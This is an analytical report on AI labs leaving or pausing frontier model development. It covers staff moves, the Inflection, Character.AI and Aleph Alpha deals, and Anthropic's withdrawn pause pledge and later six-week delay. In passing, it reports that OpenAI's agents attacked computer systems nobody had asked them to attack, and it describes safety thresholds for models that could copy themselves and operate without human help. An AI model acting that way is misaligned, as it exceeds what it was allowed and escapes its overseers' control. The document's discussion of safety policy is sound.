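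Motives are harder to read in some other cases. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's work on safeguards, resigned in February 2026 and warned of "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, according to NE Herald's *'World in peril'* (2026). Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company soon disbanded the Superalignment team, which studied how to control extremely powerful AI. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Sutskever, resigned the same month and complained publicly that safety had come second to new products. He then joined Anthropic and still worked there when he signed the 2026 statement.

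Leike's move is the most encouraging of these for a lab considering a pause, because he wanted to keep working on powerful models and chose a company with a stronger reputation for safety. But these are a few people out of many thousands, and their departures did not stop either company from training new models.

### Amodei's recruits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates and that many joined because it was known for a particular responsible practice. He asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is part of what he calls a "race to the top", in which rivals copy a company's good practices because they compete with it for staff, customers and reputation.

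Choosing an employer is stronger evidence than signing a statement. But Amodei gives no figures and does not name the practices, and new recruits have a reason to tell their chief executive that they admire the company's principles. They also had little to sacrifice, because Anthropic could offer them a responsible reputation, some of the world's best models to work on and rising shares. Amodei says the race to the top works better for the leading company. A long pause would force recruits to choose between a responsible employer and a leading one, and we cannot tell from his account how many would still come.

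### Who would leave, and what they would take with them

The people who train larger models would probably leave first, while safety researchers would have more reason to stay. At Anthropic, a complete halt could free up to two-thirds of its computing capacity, and managers could give safety researchers much of it instead of selling it all to customers. Safety researchers elsewhere would find that unusually attractive. Engineers and sales staff who look after existing products would notice little change until customers began to leave.

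Employees who resign lose the shares they have not yet earned, so some would stay through a short pause. But if the pause pushes the share price down, those shares are worth less and a rival can replace them for less money. Companies that stopped building frontier models for lack of money have already lost key people in this way, though they had much less to offer those who stayed.

Departing researchers cannot lawfully take the code or the model, but they remember which methods worked and which expensive experiments failed. Anthropic is the best evidence of how valuable that knowledge is. Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 to found it (Fortune, 2023). They had to raise money and build a company first, yet by the summer of 2022 they and their colleagues had trained a chatbot, and rumours of the project helped to hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Researchers who join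 an existing lab, as Coxon did in moving from OpenAI to Anthropic's pretraining team, can start at once.

What departing staff know goes out of date, however. Someone who leaves a paused lab in January can tell a rival about its latest methods, but someone who leaves in June can add little about training large models, because the lab has not trained any since. The rival therefore learns most from the first few people it hires.

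Automation could make most departures matter less and a few matter more. In a comment on the July statement, Anthropic researcher Alex Cloud said that Claude now ran experiments from high-level instructions, while a year earlier Cloud had still written the code. Researchers who change employers lose access to their old lab's unreleased models and have to work with whatever the new lab has. But if models do most of the routine work, a rival can concentrate on hiring the few people who are good at deciding what to try next. Pachocki, who resigned on the first night of OpenAI's crisis, is now the company's chief scientist. Losing him for good might have hurt OpenAI more than losing a hundred of the people who signed the letter.

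The moves would also give the labs that carried on more people who know how to build larger models. If the paused lab hired safety researchers from those labs in return, fewer people would be left inside them to object to what they built.

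## AI companies that stopped building frontier models

In 2024, three well-funded AI companies, Inflection AI, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha, stopped competing to build the best models. All three did so for commercial reasons, and none presented the decision as a safety measure. Rivals hired the leading researchers from Inflection and Character.AI within days. Aleph Alpha kept its team for longer and is now merging with another model developer.

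### Inflection AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the research lab DeepMind, ran Inflection, a startup of about 70 people that made a consumer chatbot. It had raised more than $1.5 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024). Investors put in $1.3 billion of that in 2023, at a valuation of $4 billion. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, his co-founder and chief scientist Karén Simonyan, and most of their staff.

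The cost of competing is a more likely reason for Inflection's change than the one the company gave, a move from consumers to business customers. Even $1.5 billion was little compared with what Google or Microsoft could spend, and a change of customers hardly explains why a company would part with nearly everyone who had built its models.

Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million. South China Morning Post's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff* reports that $620 million was for a licence to Inflection's models and about $30 million was for waiving any legal claims over the mass hiring. An unnamed person told Bloomberg that investors would get their money back, while Verdict reported that they would make a profit, though probably a smaller one than they had once expected. The fee was less than half of what they had invested, so it cannot have repaid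 everyone by itself. Either Inflection had a good deal of money left, or some investors accepted something other than cash.

Inflection also had more computing power than its few remaining employees needed, so it looked for someone to take some of it. It remained an independent company, selling to large businesses. Its status in late 2026 is unclear.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

Microsoft made a deal with Inflection without buying the company. Other large technology companies soon copied the arrangement or had reached it independently.

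The larger company first agrees with the startup's founders to hire them and much of their research team. It then pays the startup for a licence to its technology and, in Inflection's case, for a promise not to sue over the departures. The startup passes much of the money to its investors, who might otherwise try to stop the deal. The licence is non-exclusive, so the startup can keep using its models and license them to others. It keeps its name, product and remaining employees, but needs a new chief executive and usually a new plan.

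GZERO Media called Microsoft's deal with Inflection "as close to an acquisition as you can get" without making one. Competition authorities have clear powers to review mergers, but a licence combined with job offers is harder to classify. By August 2024 regulators were still examining the deal, along with a similar one by Amazon, according to The Express Tribune's *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024).

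Microsoft probably wanted the people more than the models, since its licence from OpenAI already covered stronger ones.

### Character.AI

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google because it would not release their chatbot, and they opened Character.AI to the public in September 2022. Users talk to chatbots that play celebrities, fictional characters or people they have made up. The company trained its own models from scratch. It raised $150 million in March 2023 at a valuation of $1 billion, according to CRN's *Google Gets Character.AI Co-founders In New Deal*.

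In August 2024 Google made a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI and rehired both of its founders. About 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees went with them to work on Gemini, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*. Character.AI stopped building its own large models and turned to open ones, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, which it could use without paying for their training.

Dominic Perella, the company's lawyer, became interim chief executive. He later said, in remarks quoted by EM360Tech, that "it got insanely expensive to train frontier models" and that even a very large startup would struggle to finance it. He also said the staff were divided between those who wanted to train the most advanced models possible and those from consumer companies who could see the existing product taking off. The deal split the company along roughly the same lines.

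Investors received $88 a share, about two and a half times the price in the 2023 round. At that price the whole company would have been worth about $2.5 billion, so shareholders, presumably including the founders, must have received most of Google's money.

The employees who stayed were less happy. Days after the announcement, Perella met about 100 of them at a resort in Napa, California, expecting them to yell at him, and they questioned him hard about the company's future (Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025)). That autumn, Perella said the company was still doing AI research, Benzinga reported. But according to Futurism, his successor, Karandeep Anand, told Wired that Character.AI "gave up" on its founders' aspirations, which had included giving everyone a personal superintelligence.

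### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, two years after it stopped training large models. It still had more than 20 million monthly users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). But it spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August, about $7 million a month, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* gives these figures from the bankruptcy disclosures and Reuters. Most of the computing expense was probably for running the chatbots, because long and frequent conversations use a lot of computing power.

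Character.AI also faced lawsuits from families who said its chatbots had harmed their children and, in some cases, led them to take their own lives. The company and Google agreed to settle several of the lawsuits in January 2026. In court filings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), the company attributed its failure to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also conceded in the filings that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal problems.

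The company does not seem to have failed because customers left for better models. Its best month for revenue was August 2026, two years after the Google deal. Koebler writes that the company made its product worse to save money, which may have driven some people away, but millions stayed. People who enjoy talking to a fictional character have little reason to care whether the model behind it is also good at advanced mathematics.

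On 2 December Character.ai announced the winners of a court-supervised auction. A new company called Smirks and Pangs offered just over $32 million for the app, the brand and the models (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that $24.7 million of that was cash and that a judge still had to approve the sale. Disney offered another $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims.

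Disney has also offered jobs to 66 Character.AI employees, whom it plans to pay a total of $60 million a year, three times its one-off payment for the licence. It made Anand its chief technology officer in October. Character.AI has now gone through something close to a licence-and-hire deal twice.

### Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, founded in Heidelberg in 2019, was once Germany's best-known potential rival to OpenAI. In late 2023 it announced an investment of more than $500 million from German industrial groups and others (Bergen 2024, *This German startup is Europe's best hope for developing AI advancement*). BeBeez reports that the total was €460 million, of which only €110 million paid for shares and the rest was research grants. The Decoder's *Cohere takes over Aleph Alpha* says the rest also included business and licensing commitments. Either way, the company had much less money to spend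 on training than the announcement suggested.

In September 2024 Aleph Alpha turned from building ever larger language models (LLMs) to selling PhariaAI, software that helps companies and public authorities use AI on their own data. Customers can run PhariaAI in their own data centres and choose between commercial and open models. Jonas Andrulis, the founder and chief executive, told Bloomberg that the world had changed and that he did not think a European LLM justified the investment. "Just having an European LLM is not sufficient as a business model," he said in the interview, which The Decoder quotes.

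Aleph Alpha continued some research and made no licence-and-hire deal. It later announced a new model design intended to make models easier to adapt to other alphabets and less common languages. But its chief executive, Andrulis, lost control of the company as the Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl and held more than 20% of Aleph Alpha, gained influence over its strategy and staffing. In August 2025 a former Lidl manager joined him as joint chief executive, and by October Andrulis had to give up the post.

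In April 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere agreed to acquire Aleph Alpha. The deal valued the combined company at about $20 billion, and Aleph Alpha's shareholders were to receive around 10% of it, according to a Handelsblatt report cited in CNA's *Canada's AI startup Cohere buys Germany's Aleph Alpha to expand in Europe*. That stake would be worth about $2 billion on paper, a surprisingly good result for a company that had stopped building frontier models.

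The valuation may not be reliable, however. Investors had valued Cohere at $6.8 billion only eight months earlier. The Schwarz Group, one of the largest owners of the company being sold, was also putting $600 million into the buyer, so it had an interest in a high price on both sides. The acquired company's shareholders were getting shares in a private company, which they may find hard to sell.

Aleph Alpha's public-sector customers stayed. The company had contracts with Germany's digital ministry and the state of Baden-Württemberg, and a source told The Decoder that these contracts were a major attraction for Cohere. Such customers want control over where their data goes, and Aleph Alpha could offer that without having the best model.

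The merger was nearly complete in November, according to BetaKit's *Cohere buys AI code review startup Cubic as acquisition spree continues* (2026). Cohere (2026) says it will spend part of its latest funding on computing power to train "frontier-level enterprise models". The Schwarz Group, one of Aleph Alpha's main owners, is also the lead investor in that round. It is therefore paying another company to build larger models two years after Aleph Alpha stopped pursuing them.

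| | Inflection AI | Character.AI | Aleph Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money raised | more than $1.5 billion | $150 million in its 2023 round | more than $500 million announced in 2023, of which €110 million for shares |
| Left the frontier | March 2024 | August 2024 | September 2024 |
| Founders | moved to Microsoft | moved to Google | Andrulis lost the top job in 2025 |
| Other staff | most of about 70 moved to Microsoft | about 30 of 130 moved to Google | those still there are joining Cohere |
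| Investors' return | reportedly at least their money back | 2.5 times the 2023 share price | about 10% of the merged company |
| Late 2026 | unclear | bankrupt, with the app being sold for about $32 million | merger nearly complete |

### What happened to the talent

Fewer than a quarter of Character.AI's employees went to Google, but they probably included most of the people who could have trained a frontier model. By January 2026, Shazeer was one of the leaders of Gemini and De Freitas was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). Thousands of people contributed to Google's recovery and nobody can say how much was due to Shazeer, but it is very unlikely that his return slowed Google down.

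The researchers who moved to Google may have done more to advance the frontier after Character.AI stopped building frontier models than before. They had been short of money for training at Character.AI, and Google gave them far more computing power.

Inflection's researchers affected frontier development more slowly. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI products, and he did not set up a team to build the most advanced models until November 2025, about 20 months later. For much of that time, Inflection's exit may have reduced the number of people working at the frontier. How much frontier work moved to another company therefore depended on what the new employer wanted the researchers to do. A lab that paused today would probably lose people to direct competitors, which would immediately put them to work on the next large model.

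Google paid $2.7 billion in its deal with Character.AI and hired the two founders and 30 colleagues, which works out to more than $80 million per person. The same calculation for Microsoft and Inflection gives at least $9 million. Both figures overstate the value of each person, because the payments also covered a licence and had to satisfy shareholders. They still suggest that a company will pay far more than salaries to hire a whole research team.

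Hiring a team through a licensing deal also avoids some of the usual difficulties of hiring from a competitor. The researchers arrive together and already know how to work with each other, and the new employer has already paid for the right to use what they built.

The startup has to agree to license its models, however, and a lab that had paused because it thought its technology was dangerous would have a strong reason to refuse, since the licence would give a competitor what the lab was holding back. But Character.AI's shareholders made a large profit from a deal that left the company unable to support itself, and shareholders in a paused lab whose value was falling could well press for a similar one. Whether they could force it would depend on who controlled the board.

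### Microsoft's plan to stay a few months behind

A company can also choose to stay a few months behind the frontier. Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft AI, said in an April 2025 interview with CNBC, republished by NBC San Diego, that Microsoft's aim was "to really play a very tight second", an approach he called "off-frontier". He argued that building models three or six months after the leaders was cheaper and let a company concentrate on particular uses.

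A lab that follows the frontier developers could plausibly save money, because it can see which of their methods worked and skip many of the experiments that failed. It can also wait to find out what customers want before it pays for training.

Microsoft did not stick to the plan for long. *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that the company formed a "superintelligence" team in November 2025. Five months later Suleyman said, "We must deliver the absolute frontier," and set 2027 as the date for matching the best models, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Aims to Create Large Cutting-Edge AI Models By 2027* (2026). In June 2026 he told Semafor that Microsoft had reached what had been the state of the art a few months before. He had wanted to be about that far behind in 2025, but now he described it as progress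 in a race to catch up.

This reversal does not show that following other labs is a bad business. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI had limited what Suleyman could build when he arrived, so his 2025 strategy was partly a response to that restriction, and Microsoft soon abandoned it after gaining more freedom. He had also said in the CNBC interview that Microsoft must eventually be able to manage without other companies' AI, which was hard to reconcile with always waiting for them.

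Microsoft could wait because it had the right to sell OpenAI's models. Its customers could buy frontier AI from it while its own researchers built something cheaper. A lab that paused would have no new frontier models to sell unless it resold a competitor's, much as PhariaAI lets its users plug in models from other developers. Reselling might keep some customers, but part of their money would go to the competitor, which could spend it on its next training run.

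### If the company leaving were the leader

Inflection, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha left the frontier because they were losing to competitors, so we cannot blame their later troubles on leaving. Character.AI was losing $8 million to $9 million a month when it filed for bankruptcy. If it had also been paying to train frontier models, it would probably have run out of money sooner, unless investors had given it much more. To measure the effect of leaving, we would need to compare these companies with a similar one that kept building frontier models, and the obvious candidates, such as Anthropic, had much richer backers.

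A leading lab that stopped building frontier models would be in a very different financial position from Character.AI. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter of 2026, roughly a thousand times what Character.AI earned in its best month. Character.AI lost money on its chatbots even after it stopped training large models, whereas Anthropic serves its customers at a large profit. If Anthropic stopped training, its accounts might look better for a few quarters.

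A leading lab that stopped chasing the frontier would find its customers harder to keep than Character.AI did, because many of them pay for the best model available, while Character.AI's users came for the characters. Aleph Alpha's experience suggests that the lab could keep some governments and regulated companies by offering them control over their data. But these customers would have to replace a large share of the revenue from those who want the strongest model, and there may not be enough of them.

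If a leading lab paused, the companies most eager to buy its idle computing power would include its competitors. If they used it for training, the pause would do little to reduce the total computing power spent on more capable models. This problem hardly mattered at Inflection's size. A leading lab could avoid it by selling capacity only for running existing models, but it might have to accept less money.

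Founders who had chosen a pause themselves would also have more reason to stay. Suleyman, Shazeer and De Freitas were among the first to leave their companies, and a company that can no longer build frontier models will struggle to keep leaders who want to build them. Founders who chose to pause might persuade some of their researchers to wait with them, and keeping these people would matter a great deal if the lab ever wanted to resume. Character.AI still had millions of users after August 2024, but it had lost the people who built its models, and two years later it had neither the staff nor the money to start again.

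## Anthropic makes and withdraws a promise to pause alone

Inflection, Character.AI and Aleph Alpha gave up frontier models when they could no longer afford to compete. Anthropic, by contrast, promised in September 2023 to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models, even if it was ahead of its competitors. It never paused under the promise and withdrew it in February 2026. Nine months later, it postponed a large training run anyway.

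### The 2023 promise

The promise was part of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework that any AI company published. In version 1.0, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. It put its Claude 2 model at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help.

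Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic had to protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and states could do so only at significant expense. Staff would test for dangerous abilities every three months, and also whenever a model's effective compute, which counts both computing power and improvements in method, had grown fourfold. They set the tests to give a warning while a model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute below the dangerous level, so that it could not pass that level between two tests.

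If a test triggered a warning and the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic had to pause training. It could resume after putting the safeguards in place or showing that the test had been too strict. The company also promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause". Customers would keep the models they already had during the pause.

According to a footnote in the policy, other companies' dangerous models did not make it acceptable for Anthropic's to be dangerous too. The policy allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe with AI, and only in consultation with governments. However, the board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that now elects most of the directors.

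In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement on the British government's proposals, Anthropic called the pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy it was adopting unilaterally. It expected the threat of a pause to speed up safety work, since researchers who wanted to train a larger model would first have to solve the problem holding it up.

### Exceptions, 2024 and 2025

Version 2.0, published in October 2024, made the exception much wider. If another developer reached a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because doing so would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the AI policy research institute GovAI, that this change made the promise depend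 on what rivals did.

In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a smaller promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections that May, it had not published the detailed warning tests for ASL-4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated".

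These changes were easy to miss because the first page of version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments still include maintaining its ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop most state hackers is now a recommendation for the industry, as is a strong argument that a very advanced model will not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

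Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards and could relax them if competitors did less. It now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not remove any protection already in place.

Two new kinds of document partly make up for the lost promise. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals, such as unusually ambitious security research and complete records of how Anthropic builds its models, and the company publicly grades its own progress. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, which covers some models it uses only internally and explains why it decided to go ahead despite the dangers. Anthropic mostly assesses itself, because outside review of these reports is required only in narrow circumstances.

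What remains of the pause is in Appendix A, which sets out three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their precautions, and to delay until it does |
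| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Anthropic is unlikely to find itself in the first situation. "Highly capable" originally meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. In the July 2026 version, it means models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or a doubling in the pace of progress that is probably due to automation. Anthropic would also need to be sure that nobody else was close, in an industry where the leaders are usually a few months apart. The second situation requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, which is also hard to get.

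Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February without restoring the promise to pause. Version 3.1, in April, added that the company might pause in other circumstances too and "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Later that month the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires the company to give the uncensored reports to at least 200 employees, instead of everyone with regular clearance.

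### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models had already made them out of date. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and rivals to act, but they were unlikely to be persuaded by evidence that left its own staff unsure.

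The political climate had also turned against regulation, and Anthropic doubted that it could meet the higher security standards alone. A report by the research organization RAND had described protection against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The old policy might therefore have required Anthropic to pause for years if it developed a powerful enough model.

Anthropic also argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training models.

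Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had helped develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change a month later. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says he never thought responsible companies should slow down while others refused to. He wanted the policies to make companies work harder on safety and to give regulators something to copy.

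Karnofsky's best argument is that the promise made it harder to assess models honestly. Employees assessing a new model knew that if they placed it above the next threshold, the company might have to stop, at enormous cost. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to conclude that models fell below the threshold, or that the safeguards were nearly good enough. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company that runs the tests and stands to lose from a bad result has a conflict of interest, which would get worse as the models improved. Anthropic could have given outsiders the final say on the tests, though Karnofsky considered outside review too new and experimental to depend on yet.

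He also predicts that, in the politics of early 2026, a lone pause would make Anthropic "look deluded and over-alarmist", and that rivals would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He expects some companies close behind the leaders to see a pause as an opportunity. He adds that the company in front is the most believable advocate of a general slowdown, because it can propose one without seeming desperate. He is a well-informed insider, but he gives no figures for these forecasts, and he had spent a year arguing for the change.

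Karnofsky thinks pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, which he has listed in a private document. But he is not confident that anyone could write them into a promise years in advance.

### A promise made for difficult moments

In an exchange collected in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued to Anthropic's staff that the company had little need of a promise to pause in 2023, when its models were nowhere near the thresholds. He said the promise mattered because it was supposed to hold later, when pausing would require sacrifice. He and other critics asked why anyone should believe Anthropic's next promise if it withdraws such a promise just as it starts to become hard to keep.

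Employees had often presented the promise as firm. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher, once told a sceptic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and accused him of not having read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers.

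Ó hÉigeartaigh also accused Anthropic of using the promise to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary rules when governments were more willing to consider binding ones. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the promise had "definitely played some role" in recruitment, though he thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier had mattered more. He did not accept that the promise had weakened regulation. If he is right about recruitment, Anthropic benefited for more than two years from its promise to pause, then withdrew it before it had delayed any training.

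Thomas largely accepted the criticism of how Anthropic had described the policy. He wrote that no version had explained exactly what a "commitment" was, but the original text and many employees, including him, had made it sound much more ironclad than it was. He said this showed "pretty poor judgement". His colleague Sam Bowman said the company had misjudged how willing governments and rivals would be to cooperate. Karnofsky, who was less apologetic, pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. He thought that dropping the promise at the last possible moment would have looked much worse.

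Few critics wanted Anthropic to keep the old policy. Habryka called it "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but said people who break promises should face consequences. Mowshowitz thanked the company for announcing the change in advance and proposed that everyone describe its new commitments as intentions.

Williams and Freund were hostile to Anthropic's decision at first but came to view it more favourably. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they preferred an honest policy to one the company would abandon under pressure. But they noted that eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks, and they feared some would use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing anything like Anthropic's Risk Reports. They also named some promises Anthropic could still have made alone that would have demanded little of it,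 such as a minimum number of staff working on its safety goals.

Anthropic seems to have been right that its old policy was badly designed, but its critics also seem to have been right that the company had gained from a promise it would not keep. A future promise to pause would be more believable if someone outside the company could decide when it applied. Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a significant sacrifice by pausing for an extended period.

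### From a conditional offer to a six-week delay

In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. It said it would slow down if its rivals verifiably did the same. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* says it dismissed this at the time as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. That is probably true of one company's offer, but if several labs made the same offer and someone could check that they kept to it, their offers would amount to an agreement.

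On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that the industry "must slow the pace" at which it improves its models. Progress had accelerated sharply since the summer because AI was doing more of the research, and OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Now he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

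Anthropic would take only one of the plan's three steps alone. It promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with desks, badges and laptops, and publish their main findings without its approval. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, which might require exemptions from competition law, as Știrile ProTV's *Încă un semnal de alarmă în privința Inteligenței Artificiale* reported. The third was coordination with governments such as China's. Amodei said pacing did not mean halting, and he thought a broad international pause was unlikely in the near future because countries would struggle to verify it, according to 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави*.

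The day before the essay appeared, Joe Benton, who had recently left one of Anthropic's safety teams, said his former colleagues across the industry believed they could either stop and be replaced by less conscientious people, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and alignment. It had also put general release of new frontier models on hold until it was better at detecting misuse, and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to research how to make later models more capable. No incident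 had caused the delay, and Anthropic would extend it if the work was not finished by January, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic slowed down alone nine months after saying it could not commit to doing so. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, it would be giving up almost half its lead. The true loss is probably smaller, because less ambitious training work continues. Profile's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that Amodei expected this work to recover some of the lost time, but far from all of it. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, so some of its researchers had new work during the delay.

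Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm any of this, because only the company knew the original date and only the company will decide when it is ready. Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its October share prospectus, so part of November's announcement was not new. It also released new Claude models on 22 September and 9 November. Still, a false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something.

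The company's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement and were up more than 11% by early afternoon. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, so we can't tell from the rise what investors thought of the delay.

Six weeks is too short to meet Mowshowitz's test of an extended pause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also finds a weakness in Amodei's case for staying in front. Amodei concedes that the race to the top also works, with less force, for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic therefore doesn't have to speed up the AI race to improve other companies' behaviour. By Amodei's own account, a company that paused and fell to second place would lose only some of its influence.

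### Could Anthropic pause alone if it wanted to?

Anthropic has enough cash to pause for several months, but its long-term compute contracts would make a pause of several years much harder to afford. In 2023 it promised to arrange its finances so that it could pause, but the governance commitments in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy do not include that promise.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so company law gives its directors more freedom than those of most businesses to weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue, so shareholders who lost money in a pause would find it hard to argue that they had not been told of the risk.

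Angry investors would also find it hard to replace the people responsible for a pause. They could sell their shares, but the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, so they could not vote in directors who would restart training. The trust could also choose directors who wanted a longer pause than Amodei did, though the current policy does not require it to. Karnofsky's account suggests that the pressure for change came from the company's own staff and management.

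Legal power may not be enough, as OpenAI's directors found when they dismissed Sam Altman. Anthropic's directors would probably face less resistance if Amodei supported the pause and explained it, since many staff joined because of the company's reputation for safety. But those employees also own shares. Google and Amazon both invest in Anthropic and supply its compute, and Google also competes with it directly.

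Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, before Amodei's announcement, so those launches aren't evidence of how Google will respond to it. If Anthropic's security work is unfinished in January, the company will have to decide whether to give up more of its lead, this time under scrutiny from public shareholders and with no promise obliging it to wait.

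## Anthropic turns down sales: the Pentagon and Mythos

In the last week of February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause alone and refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. Less than six weeks later, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to sell to the public. Anthropic gave up sales by setting these limits, but it kept developing new models throughout.

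### The two refused uses

The US armed forces were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, planning and cyber operations. The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) wanted permission to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic asked for exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It said current models were not reliable enough to control such weapons and offered to help the department improve them, but the department did not accept.

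The talks reached an impasse after months, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026). On 27 February, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's models. Hegseth announced he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the government to keep a supplier's products out of its own work and its contractors' work. Anthropic said no American company had ever received the label.

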